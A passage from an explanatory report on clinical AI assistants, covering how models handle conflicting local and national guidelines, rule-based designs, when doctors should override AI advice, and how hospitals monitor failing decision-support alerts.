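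A local protocol may contradict what a model learned about medicine in training. The model can then err by ignoring a correct document or following an incorrect one. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors with 81 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight. Pairing web pages that gave opposite answers produced 920 test cases. The table shows the share of correct answers.

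| Model | No page | Correct page | Incorrect page | Both, correct one first | Both, incorrect one first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| Meditron3-8B, a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 83.3% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% |

When Meditron3-8B started with a wrong answer and received a correct page, it kept the wrong answer in 38.3% of cases. When it started with a right answer and received an incorrect page, the page misled it in 31.9% of cases. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 66.5% and 58.7%. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues conclude that both models are more likely to fail by relying on what they learned in training than by following a misleading page.

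But the two rates apply to very different numbers of cases. Meditron3-8B started with a wrong answer in only 17.6% of cases, and 38.3% of those is about 7% of the total. An incorrect page turned a right answer into a wrong one in roughly a quarter of all cases. If a model already answers most questions correctly, following a bad document can therefore do more harm than ignoring a good one. At a real hospital, which error does more harm also depends on how often the search returns a bad document.

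These models are small or old by now, and they were tested on web pages rather than hospital protocols. Still, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 81.1% when the incorrect page came first, so a designer who supplies both local and national guidance should test the assistant with the documents in both orders.

In *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 cases in which guidelines from an American society and a French, British, Canadian or pan-European one recommend different brain or spine imaging. For a suspected stroke, for example, American guidance favours a quick CT scan, while French hospitals put more emphasis on early MRI.

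| Number of cases out of 30 | GPT-o3 | Mistral Large | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the American advice, question in English | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Chose the American advice, question in French | 26 | 24 | 25 |
| Followed the American guideline when the prompt named it | 23 | 24 | 26 |
| Followed the other guideline when the prompt named it | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| Followed the other guideline after a web search | 24 | 19 | 15 |
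| Followed the other guideline with its full text attached | 27 | 24 | 26 |

A hospital in Lille cannot assume that a question in French will get an answer based on French guidelines, even from a model made by Mistral, a French company. Even when the question named a non-American guideline, the models followed it in only about a third of cases. Attaching the guideline's text solved most of the problem. Thirty cases are too few to rank the three models, which date from early 2025 or before.

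Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge localization is associated with higher performance of domestic large language models*, found a similar pattern in a Chinese radiotherapy exam. Most of GPT-5's errors came from differences between Western and Chinese guidelines, even though the prompt had asked for Chinese practice. Translating the questions into English did not help.

Newer models usually detect that a document has changed the advice, but they do not always apply the whole change. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an old recommendation and the relevant text of the revised guideline for each of 1,709 revisions. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the changes and gave clinically correct advice for 91.6%, but included every important part of the new recommendation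 for only 77.9%. When Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, failed, it often left out a condition about which patients qualify or made the advice sound too strong or too weak.

A designer could try to prevent such errors with a firmer instruction. When Zeng, Zhan and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to give priority to the revised guideline, it kept outdated advice in 4.3% of answers instead of 5.9%, but it did not apply the whole change significantly more often. A firm instruction can also do harm when the document itself is outdated. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, an outdated document overturned 30% of Llama's correct answers and 37% of Qwen's when the prompt only included it, and 66% and 75% when the prompt told the models to follow it. A hospital that tells its assistant to follow the protocol strictly therefore has more reason to keep the protocol up to date.

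### Turning a protocol into rules

A hospital can also turn a protocol into a decision tree or a program. In *CPGPrompt*, Deng, Martin and colleagues (2026) had a language model convert three Canadian guidelines for family doctors, on headache, low back pain and suspected prostate cancer, into decision trees. The software works through a tree by asking GPT-4o one yes-or-no question at a time, such as whether the patient has a thunderclap headache. A "yes" leads to an action, in this case referral to an emergency department, and a "no" leads to the next question. The software records every answer, so a clinician can see which step went wrong.

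Deng and colleagues tested the system on 323 invented patients. It referred every patient who needed a referral, but so would a program that referred everybody. All 99 back pain patients and 91 of the 96 prostate patients needed a referral. Only the headache test included many patients who did not, 30 in all. The published figures imply that the system referred 21 or 22 of them anyway, often because it mishandled phrases such as "no red flag symptoms".

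Choosing the exact pathway was harder. Deng and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The average F1 score was 0.77 for prostate cancer, 0.72 for back pain and 0.44 for headache. Prostate referrals depend mainly on a blood test with clear cut-offs, while the headache guideline relies on descriptions of symptoms and has 24 possible actions. People also had to check the trees, because the language model had sometimes miscounted how many criteria a patient had to meet or mishandled time limits.

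In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the language model a smaller role. The model reads the record and fills in fixed fields. An ordinary program then calculates the cancer's stage and applies the guideline to reach a decision, and the language model writes the treatment plan within the limits of that decision. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 helped write the program, and the researchers checked it.

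In one experiment with lung cancer cases, a small language model and the program received the same patient facts and the correct stage, and each chose which of the guideline's scenarios applied. The table shows how often each one's choice matched the treating clinicians' plan.

| Method | Exact scenario | Right group of scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a list of scenarios | 38.3% | 54.4% |
| With the guideline's rules for each scenario added | 59.5% | 75.2% |
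| With step-by-step reasoning added | 58.3% | 94.2% |
| With nine worked examples added | 35.4% | 93.3% |
| With a vote over five answers added | 36.1% | 93.3% |
| Program | 79.9% | 94.2% |

Step-by-step reasoning led the model to the right group of scenarios as often as the program, but did not help it pick the exact scenario within that group. Worked examples made the model much worse at picking the exact scenario. Most of the program's advantage came from patients whose cancer had spread, for whom it was right in 86.8% of cases, compared with 52.1% for the best of the other methods. The gap was about four percentage points for the remaining patients.

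The program depends heavily on the facts it receives. In another test, it chose the right scenario in 67.0% of cases when the language model had filled in fixed fields, but in only 24.7% when it worked from a free-text summary and the model's estimate of the stage.

Lu and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, about a thirtieth the size of Saint-Luc's model, so the results may not apply to the best current models. The benefit also varied. On a large set of multiple-choice cancer questions, the program improved accuracy by less than half a percentage point over the best alternative.

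### Choosing between the three designs

| Design | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol text in a fixed prompt | A few pages that apply to most questions | More text brings in more competing advice |
| Retrieval | A large collection that changes often | The search may return the wrong page or an old one |
| Executable rules | Dose limits, counts, cut-offs and prohibitions | Staff must write and check the rules, and wrong patient facts lead to wrong decisions |

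The amount of text the model receives matters in the first two designs. When Lu and colleagues gave the model the guidance for all nine lung cancer scenarios instead of the one the program had selected, agreement with the reference treatment plans fell by 15.7 points. When the model selected the scenario itself, agreement fell by only 4.7 points. In Bergamaschi and colleagues' main test, Gemini 3.8 Flash followed the guidance in 83.1% of cases without help and in 96.2% when the researchers supplied the right excerpt. A hospital could expect at most 96.2% from retrieval with this model, because a real search will sometimes find the wrong page.

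A hospital can combine the designs by putting a page of basic local facts in every prompt, retrieving the protocol for the condition in question, and coding rules for the prohibitions that are most dangerous to break. It would not have to convert every protocol into a program, which would take a lot of effort and work poorly for vague criteria.

### An order of precedence

An assistant that combines several sources needs an order of priority for them. No study has tested a complete order. The one below combines the evidence above with the distinction between hard constraints and defaults.

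1. A program outside the language model applies the hard constraints. It removes forbidden options before the model answers and checks the answer again afterwards.
2. The local protocol supplies the default. If it has expired or does not cover the condition, national guidance takes its place.
3. A documented fact about the patient can displace the default but never a hard constraint. The assistant cites the entry and its date.
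4. The model's general knowledge fills any gap that remains, and the assistant labels that part of the answer.
5. The clinician sees any conflict between sources that affects the advice for this patient.

The third step requires a documented fact because a model could otherwise justify almost any departure from the protocol. In the Saint-Luc pilot, the assistant wrote that a patient's doctors were considering palliative care. This was true, but nobody had recorded it. The next such guess could be wrong, and a doctor would have no record to check it against.

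The assistant should also take its citations from the pages the software retrieved, not from the model's memory. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 32,155 recommendations. GPT-5 recognised 79.5% of them in a conversation and followed 63.2%, but named the right guideline for only 29.7%.

The fifth step needs a limit because guidelines conflict too often for an assistant to list every conflict. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) examined rules for SGLT2 inhibitors, a single class of diabetes drugs, and found 2,442 pairs of rules that conflict only when a patient has several conditions. These pairs made up 90.6% of all the conflicts. A clinician needs to see only the few that apply to the patient. *ARCagent* (2026) describes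 a system that keeps a register of known conflicts and warns the clinician when a question involves one. When asked about exercise therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome, an ordinary language model answered only that major guidelines do not recommend it, while this system also reported that guidance conflicts.

### A patient who fits neither guideline

In an invented example, a 66-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes needs a second drug because metformin no longer controls her blood sugar. National guidance recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, which makes the kidneys pass sugar into the urine. Her hospital's protocol, reviewed this year, recommends gliclazide because it is much cheaper, and reserves SGLT2 inhibitors for patients who cannot take gliclazide.

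She has taken both before. Gliclazide twice sent her to the emergency department with dangerously low blood sugar. She developed ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood, while taking an SGLT2 inhibitor, and her hospital therefore rules out giving her the drug again.

The program therefore removes SGLT2 inhibitors first. The protocol then recommends gliclazide, but her two emergency visits rule it out, and the protocol's only alternative is an SGLT2 inhibitor, which the program has already removed. The model could use its general knowledge to suggest linagliptin, which rarely causes low blood sugar, and state that the suggestion comes from outside the protocol. It should also warn that ketoacidosis can mean a patient needs insulin, which her doctor has to consider before choosing any tablet. The program then checks linagliptin against her allergies and the hospital's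 drug list. The disagreement between local and national guidance needs only a brief note, since she can take neither gliclazide nor an SGLT2 inhibitor.

The hospital could test its assistant by changing her history and leaving everything else the same.

| Past problems in the record | Advice the assistant should give |
|---|---|
| None | Gliclazide, with a note that national guidance prefers an SGLT2 inhibitor |
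| Low blood sugar on gliclazide | An SGLT2 inhibitor |
| Ketoacidosis on an SGLT2 inhibitor | Gliclazide, with a warning that she may need insulin |
| Both | Linagliptin as a suggestion from outside the protocol, with the same warning |

An assistant that always gave the protocol's first choice would name the right drug only in the first and third versions, and one that always followed national guidance would name it only in the second.

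The order of precedence does not help if the assistant never sees the relevant fact. Suppose the ketoacidosis appears only in a letter from another hospital, and ten more recent letters exist. An assistant with Saint-Luc's limits would not retrieve it. Because ketoacidosis is not an allergy, it may also be missing from her allergy list. The program would then find nothing to block, her emergency visits would rule out gliclazide, and the assistant would correctly apply the protocol and recommend an SGLT2 inhibitor. To prevent this, the hospital could search every outside letter on arrival for a short list of dangerous drug reactions. A pharmacist would enter any it finds in a fixed field that the program checks.

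## When doctors depart from the recommendation

However well a hospital sets up its software, some facts will reach the doctor but not the system, and the doctor can then override the recommendation. Psychologists were arguing about when people should do this long before hospitals had such software.

### The broken leg

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that predicts a man will very probably go to the cinema on a particular evening. A sensible observer who knows that the man has just broken his leg would ignore the formula and predict that he will stay at home.

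Even a well-made formula would leave out broken legs, because so few people have a newly broken leg on any given evening that nobody could estimate its effect from ordinary data. The observer doesn't need data, because the effect is obvious. The argument for overriding a model is that no model includes every rare fact that matters, so a person who knows such a fact should use it. For example, a doctor who knew that intensive care had kept pneumonia patients with asthma alive would have had good reason to reject the model's low risk estimate for them.

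However, most of Meehl's evidence favoured formulas. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a 1996 preface in which Meehl counts 136 studies and says clinicians were more accurate than the statistical method in no more than 5% of them. The early studies covered a narrow range of outcomes, and all but one of those in the 1954 book predicted success in training or education, reoffending, or recovery from a severe mental illness.

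A clinician who sees the formula's answer and overrides it only for a good reason might still do better than the clinician or the formula alone. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued that clinicians who are free to override the formula find too many exceptions, so their mistaken changes outnumber their correct ones and accuracy falls. They thought that clinicians might gain an advantage by overriding less often, but that researchers had not yet tested this properly.

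A broken leg is also an unusually easy exception to judge, because anyone can check it and it almost certainly changes the outcome. A doctor's impression that a patient is too frail for a drug is harder to check, and its effect on the outcome is less certain.

### Blood thinners for an irregular heartbeat

Atrial fibrillation, a common type of irregular heartbeat, makes a stroke about five times as likely. Anticoagulants (blood thinners) such as warfarin prevent many of these strokes but can cause life-threatening bleeding. In 2006 an American guideline began to base the decision to prescribe them on the CHADS2 score. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke. The guideline recommended an anticoagulant for patients with two or more points and allowed aspirin for the others.

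In *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2022) studied 113,270 American veterans diagnosed with atrial fibrillation between 2002 and 2013. They searched the notes of nearly 5,800 doctors and treated each doctor's first mention of the guideline's score as the date the doctor became aware of the guideline. After that date, the share of patients prescribed anticoagulants fell by 4.9 percentage points among those with low scores and rose by 1.6 points among those with high scores. But doctors still departed from the guideline in more than 40% of cases, so most departures were not due to ignorance of it.

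Whether a departure was wise depends on how much the drug would have lowered that patient's risk of a stroke. The researchers estimated this benefit from eight trials that randomly assigned patients to receive an anticoagulant or not. They compared treated and untreated patients with similar characteristics, and used machine learning to find which characteristics made the benefit larger or smaller. To test the method, they made estimates from seven trials and checked them against the eighth. The estimates predicted who benefited more, but exaggerated the differences between patients by a factor of about two, so the researchers reduced the estimated differences.

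They then estimated the benefit for each veteran. An anticoagulant would lower the risk of a stroke within a year by about three percentage points for a patient near the bottom of the range and six for one near the top. Doctors treated 49.8% of patients and prevented 49.4% of the strokes that treating everybody would have prevented, about the same as if they had chosen patients at random. If their departures from the recommendation had reflected real differences in benefit, they would have treated the patients with more to gain and prevented a larger share of the strokes.

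| Who receives an anticoagulant | Share of preventable strokes prevented | Strokes prevented per 10,000 patients in a year |
|---|---|---|
| The patients doctors actually chose | 49.4% | 202 |
| The patients doctors would choose if all were aware of the score | 50.6% | 207 |
| The same number as now, highest CHADS2 scores first | 56.3% | 230 |
| The same number as now, largest estimated benefits first | 60.3% | 247 |

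If doctors strictly followed the CHADS2 score, they would prevent 14% more strokes than they do with their own choices, and a better guideline would prevent 22% more. Making every doctor aware of the score would achieve very little, partly because they would also treat slightly more patients.

Abaluck and colleagues checked whether doctors knew something the researchers' estimates had missed. They calculated how likely doctors were to treat each kind of patient, but this did not predict any further benefit in the trials. Facts in the veterans' records that might justify caution, such as past bleeding, falls or failure to take medicines reliably, explained few of the doctors' choices. Fear of bleeding may explain some. In an earlier survey, doctors overestimated how often warfarin causes bleeding in the brain by a factor of more than ten.

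### How a missing harm changed the conclusion

These results strongly support Dawes, Faust and Meehl, but they depend on the assumption that the drug raised every patient's risk of bleeding by 1.8 percentage points. The researchers assumed this because the trials did not show which patients' risk the drug raised more.

In *Are Guidelines Worth Following?*, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2025) reconsidered that assumption and largely reversed their earlier conclusion. They found that the veterans with the most to gain from an anticoagulant also tended to have a higher risk of bleeding without it. If the drug multiplies that risk instead of adding a fixed amount, the patients CHADS2 prioritizes may also suffer the most harm.

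Suppose an anticoagulant prevents 30 strokes per 1,000 patients in one group and 60 per 1,000 in another of the same size. A hospital can prevent 180 strokes by treating 4,000 patients chosen at random, half from each group, or by treating 3,000 from the group that benefits more.

| How the hospital prevents 180 strokes | Bleeds if the drug causes 18 per 1,000 in both groups | Bleeds if it causes 9 per 1,000 in the first group and 27 in the second |
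|---|---|---|
| Treats 4,000 patients at random | 72 | 72 |
| Treats 3,000 patients with more to gain | 54 | 81 |

If treatment adds the same bleeding risk for everyone, the guideline's approach is clearly better, and no doctors did better than CHADS2 in the study's simulations. If treatment adds more bleeding risk for patients with more to gain from it, the guideline's approach causes more bleeds than random treatment for the same number of strokes prevented. Under that assumption, more than 90% of doctors did better than CHADS2 in the simulations.

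The trials do not show which assumption is right. For each extra percentage point of underlying bleeding risk, the drug's harm rose by an estimated 0.30 points, but the standard error was 0.42, so the true figure could be zero or much higher. Doctors who seemed to choose almost at random may therefore have been avoiding a danger that the guideline left out. Even so, not every departure would be wise, since doctors varied widely in how often they prescribed the drug. The researchers suggest that a ranking based on many doctors' choices might work better than the existing guidelines, but nobody has shown that it would improve outcomes.

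The method has other limits. The trials included fewer than 5,000 patients, and their untreated patients had a lower risk of bleeding than the veterans (2.7% against 5.0%). Drug trials often leave out the patients most likely to suffer harm. *Trials Avoid High Risk Patients and Underestimate Drug Harms* (Abaluck, Agha and Shah, 2025) found that patients at high risk of serious side effects from cancer drugs were a quarter as likely to join a trial as those at low risk. A patient may also die of something else before an anticoagulant can prevent a stroke. *Overestimation of anticoagulant benefit in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Shah, van Walraven and colleagues) points out that guidelines ignore this possibility and so overstate the benefit for people with a short life expectancy. Finally, a doctor may know something about the patient that is not in any record.

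### Experiments with AI advice

Experiments can avoid some of these problems because the researchers know the right answer, or at least have experts' agreed view of it. In some experiments, clinicians had no more information than the system. For example, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked 13 doctors to diagnose 100 still images of the ear, first alone and three months later with an AI system's predictions. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 90%, but the system alone was right for 95% of images.

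In 499 cases, a doctor's first diagnosis differed from the system's. The doctors accepted the system's answer in 395 of these and were right in 379. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in only 33, which leaves 71 rejections where the doctor was wrong. The system was wrong about five images, which accounted for 65 of the 1,300 readings. The doctors wrongly accepted its answer in 16 of those readings and correctly rejected it in 33, so the system was also wrong in at most 16 of the 71. The rejections therefore corrected 33 of the system's errors but replaced a correct answer with a wrong one at least 55 times.

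The researchers kept only images that two specialists agreed on, which probably made the test easier for the system than ordinary practice would be. A doctor in a clinic could also ask about symptoms or test the patient's hearing.

*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) reports a similar pattern for Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In about 1,030 assessments, examiners rejected correct AI advice and gave a wrong diagnosis 16% of the time, and rejected incorrect advice and gave the right diagnosis 5% of the time. Experts were more likely than other examiners to abandon a correct first answer even though the AI agreed with it.

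Overrides did much better in an experiment on complex cases of sepsis. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examined a system that recommends fluids and drugs to support blood pressure. In the records of 6,928 patients, the system's advice looked better overall than the doctors' treatment, but not in some kinds of complex case, such as patients with abnormal results in several organ systems. The researchers then gave 228 American critical care doctors up to six complex written cases, for which five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment.

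Doctors who saw a single recommended treatment made an optimal choice in 56.3% of decisions, compared with the 31.8% they would have reached by always following the recommendation. Departing from the advice clearly improved their choices. It is less clear that the advice helped them, because doctors who received no advice made an optimal choice in 47.1% of decisions, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

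Many of these departures were partial. When the recommendation was poor, doctors often chose a treatment one step away, such as a neighbouring dose, and these choices were far more likely to be optimal than treatments further away. Sivaraman and colleagues think the recommendation prompted doctors to reconsider the case. If so, doctors improved on the advice without needing information that the system lacked.

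The form of the advice also matters. Doctors in the sepsis experiment who saw two or three options did about as well as those without advice. In a radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), doctors followed a wrong diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases when a language model gave it first in a list of possible diagnoses, compared with 25% to 31% when it came in the model's standard answer. Neither experiment suggests that a list helps doctors reject bad advice.

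Doctors can give the same wrong diagnosis as a system without copying it. To account for this, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) also ran the system in consultations where doctors could not see its suggestions. When the system was wrong, doctors gave the same diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if they had seen the system's, and in 19 of 47 (40%) if they had not. Without the second group, all 29 errors would have seemed to be caused by the system. Even the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

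Doctors can also fail to act on information that the system lacks. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had an AI system wrongly label fictional patients as either very or barely sensitive to a treatment. Doctors then treated a series of these patients and saw the results, but struggled to learn from them that the labels were wrong and all the patients were equally sensitive.

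Sometimes the system has knowledge that the doctor lacks. Bergamaschi and colleagues asked nine primary care doctors to write treatment plans, then revise them after seeing AI recommendations. Adherence to guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. The doctors left out many of the suggestions and made very few harmful changes. They relied on the AI most for hospital and specialist cases outside their usual work. But the study measured agreement with guidelines, so a justified exception would have counted as a failure to follow them.

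Only the experiments by Vinas and colleagues clearly gave doctors a decisive fact that the system did not have. The others mainly tested whether doctors can recognise bad advice from the same evidence the system used, which is harder than noticing a decisive fact it lacks. A more direct test would hide one important fact from the system in half the cases and compare how often doctors overrode the system in each half.

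### When overrides help

Overrides improve decisions if the gains from justified exceptions exceed the losses from mistaken ones. Let s be the share of overrides that correct an error, and assume that the rest replace right advice with wrong. Let G be the average gain from correcting an error and L the average loss from introducing one. Overrides help when

s × G > (1 − s) × L, or s > L / (G + L).

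Suppose doctors override a system 100 times, correcting an error in 30 cases and replacing right advice with wrong in the other 70. The overrides produce 40 more wrong decisions than following the system would have. If all errors are equally serious, overriding is worthwhile only if more than half of the overrides are correct. With 30 correct out of 100, it is worthwhile only if the benefit of correcting an error is more than 70/30, or about 2.3, times the harm of introducing one. That could be true if a correct override prevents a fatal drug reaction and a mistaken one leads only to an extra blood test.

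These doctors may still be good at spotting errors. Suppose the 100 overrides come from 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right. The doctors override 30 of the 100 wrong recommendations (30%) and 70 of the 900 right ones (7.8%). They are almost four times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, but most of their overrides are mistakes because there are so many more right recommendations. Clinical officers in Kenya also rejected unsafe red alerts more often than safe ones, though by a smaller margin.

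The same doctors would improve decisions at a hospital where the system is wrong more often.

| Per 1,000 recommendations | System right 90% of the time | System right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations that doctors correct | 30 of 100 | 90 of 300 |
| Right recommendations that doctors replace | 70 of 900 | 54 of 700 |
| Right decisions without overrides | 900 | 700 |
| Right decisions with overrides | 860 | 736 |

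A rule about when to override the system can therefore work at one hospital and do harm at another. A hospital that knows only the system's average accuracy elsewhere cannot tell which column describes its own situation.

### Recording reasons and withholding advice

A hospital can learn which overrides help by asking doctors to choose a reason for each one from a short list. The reasons could be that the record lacks a fact about the patient, the system misread a fact, the treatment is unavailable, the patient prefers something else, or the doctor's clinical judgement differs. The hospital can check the first four by consulting the patient, the record or the pharmacy.

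Suppose that 25 of the 100 overrides in the example cite a fact of this kind, and 20 of them are correct. The other 75 cite only a different judgement, and 10 of them are correct. If doctors made only the first 25, the number of right decisions would rise from 900 to 915 instead of falling to 860. The hospital would lose 10 good corrections but avoid 65 mistakes. It could get much of this benefit without forbidding the other overrides, by asking doctors to discuss them with a colleague first unless the patient needs treatment at once.

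Asking for a reason only when doctors disagree also makes it easier to agree. In The Hospitalist's *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, one hospital doctor describes colleagues who hesitated because they were uncomfortable overriding a system. Another doctor replies that alerts leave a record hospitals can learn from. Both can be right, so the form should take only a few seconds. Doctors already override between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, according to a review cited in *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), so requiring a long form for each override would probably produce careless answers.

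If doctors keep giving the same reason for departing from the recommendation, the hospital should change the system. A missing laboratory result may need a new data connection, and a drug the hospital doesn't stock may need a change to the local protocol. At the Korean hospital that tested Watson for Oncology, a record of doctors' reasons would soon have shown that the stomach cancer drug S-1 was missing from Watson's options.

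*Learning from Disagreement*, whose corresponding author works for a company, goes further and proposes using each override as training data. An override shows which of two actions a doctor preferred for a particular patient, and developers already train language models on such comparisons. But a model trained on all 100 overrides in the example would learn from 70 mistakes and only 30 corrections. A hospital would need independent clinicians to review the overrides before using them for training, though the atrial fibrillation studies show that even careful researchers can change their verdict on who was right.

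The system could also withhold its least certain recommendations. Suppose it withholds 200 of the 1,000, and 60 of these would have been wrong. Of the remaining 800, 40 are wrong, so 95% are right. But doctors must now make 200 decisions without advice, and the system would have been right in 140 of them. The total number of right decisions rises from 900 to 910 if doctors are right in 75% of these cases, but falls to 880 if they are right in only 60%. Withholding advice helps only if doctors do better without it than they would have done with it.

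In the sepsis experiment, doctors who saw no recommendations did better than they would have by always following them, but no better than doctors who saw the recommendations and could adjust them. Hiding the recommendations for complex cases might therefore not have helped.

Withholding uncertain predictions also does not help when nobody has entered a relevant fact. Meehl's formula gives the same high probability that a man will go to the cinema before and after he breaks his leg, so a rule that withholds predictions when the formula is uncertain would not withhold this one.

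## Monitoring one system at many hospitals

Doctors can override bad advice, but when a system stops giving advice, they have nothing to override, and the hospital may not notice for years.

*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes a reminder that gradually stopped working at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The hospital's record system reminded doctors to order a yearly thyroid test for patients who had taken amiodarone for at least a year. Amiodarone controls abnormal heart rhythms but often makes the thyroid underactive. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the reminder, which kept looking for code 40. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so their reminders continued. New patients had the new code, but they would not have triggered a reminder in their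 first year even if it had been updated. The number of reminders therefore didn't change at first, then fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new code replaced them.

Wright found the fault by chance in February 2013, more than three years later, while demonstrating the system. The reminder failed to appear for several test patients, and the hospital fixed the fault the next day. By then the reminder had appeared 23,519 times instead of the expected 33,293, a shortfall of 29%. Fewer patients were affected than reminders missed, because one patient could trigger the same reminder many times.

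The team then drew a graph for each of the hospital's 201 active alerts and investigated three more failures.

| Alert | What went wrong | Error in the number of alerts | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's code changed | 9,774 too few | Over three years |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added conditions about sex and smoking but left them blank, so no child qualified | 176,708 too few | 850 days |
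| All reminders | A software upgrade contained a programming error | 859,182 too many | A few days |
| Aspirin or a similar drug for heart disease | An outside drug database failed after a restart and listed no such drugs | 69,592 too many | 19 days |

Staff quickly reported the two failures that produced too many alerts, but nobody reported the two that produced too few. One of the excess alerts, after the upgrade, suggested a mammogram for a two-month-old boy.

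The medical rules were sound, and none of these failures involved a statistical model or a change in the patients. Testing the rules at another hospital would not have revealed that Brigham and Women's had changed a code. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) reports similar failures across organisations and record systems. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more that arose from how hospitals record the way a patient takes a drug.

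The 2016 study also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the senior doctors responsible for hospital software. Twenty-seven had seen at least one such failure. Twenty-four had heard about failures from users, but only six had found any by reviewing reports on how the alerts were performing. The sample was small and not representative, but it suggests that many hospitals relied on complaints, which are a poor way to discover a missing alert.

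### What to track at each hospital

A hospital can check some things within a day, while others take months.

| What to track | When the hospital can know | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as drug codes, units, missing results and software versions | The same day | A changed code or a broken data connection |
| Number of alerts | The same day | An alert that has stopped or is appearing for the wrong patients |
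| Overrides and the reasons for them | Within a week | A missing fact, an unavailable drug or a badly chosen threshold |
| Calibration | After the outcomes are known | Predicted risks that are too high or too low |
| Missed cases | After staff review records | Patients the system should have flagged |
| Patients' outcomes | Weeks or months later | Whether care has improved |

Monitoring the inputs would have revealed the amiodarone fault first. A weekly list of drug codes that appear in a rule but in no new prescription would have included code 40 by the end of 2009. Counting alerts would have worked better for the lead reminder, which should have appeared about 208 times a day. It would have worked poorly for amiodarone, because the count fell so slowly that a baseline drawn from recent months would have fallen too. For such an alert, the hospital should track the share of eligible patients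 who trigger it, and identify eligible patients by the drug's name so that the check does not depend on the same code as the alert.

The hospital can also test each important alert every night on an invented patient, such as a man who has taken amiodarone for two years and never had a thyroid test. The test has to create him from the current drug list each night, because a test patient saved before November 2009 would have kept code 40, and the reminder would have continued to appear for him.

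Overrides are harder to interpret. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, a clinician at Brigham and Women's says, "The sepsis flag I often disagree with", and doubts that it ever led to the discovery of a new case. The alert may have been wrong, or right but too late to be useful. Recording the reason for each override would help distinguish the two.

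To find missed cases, reviewers have to check patients the system did not flag. If 1% of those patients had the condition, a random sample of 100 records would contain about one missed case. Reviewers can find more by starting with patients who moved unexpectedly to intensive care or left hospital with the diagnosis. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* (Awais and Rehman, 2026) similarly suggests that radiology departments review overrides, safety incidents and cases where the software and the radiologist disagreed, since nobody can check every scan. These targeted samples help find faults but overstate how common they are, so a hospital also needs a random sample to estimate sensitivity.

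### Outcomes arrive late, and alerts change them

A hospital may learn within days whether a patient developed sepsis, but it must wait six months to learn how many of this month's cancer patients survived that long. If it waits for such results, a fault can affect six months of patients before the first clear sign appears.

Acting on the alerts also changes the results, as in the pneumonia and radiotherapy examples. If 40 of 100 flagged patients would get dangerously ill without early treatment and doctors prevent 15 of these cases, only 25 of the alerts will look correct. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions in which a model's effect on care made its predictions less accurate over time.

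Running the system silently before launch gives a hospital a baseline unaffected by alerts, but the baseline becomes outdated as patients and treatments change. A health system with many hospitals can also switch the alerts on at its hospitals in a random order and run the system silently at those still waiting. For a few months, the waiting hospitals show what happens without alerts. Once all the hospitals have switched the alerts on, staff can still record which treatment followed each alert, so that analysts check whether treatment prevented a case before counting the alert as a false alarm.

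### Detecting a drop with 20 cases a month

Suppose a sepsis alert normally detects 80% of cases and its sensitivity falls to 65%. How soon a hospital notices depends on how many cases it treats. With n cases in a month, chance alone makes the observed sensitivity vary by a typical amount called the standard error:

standard error = √(0.8 × 0.2 / n).

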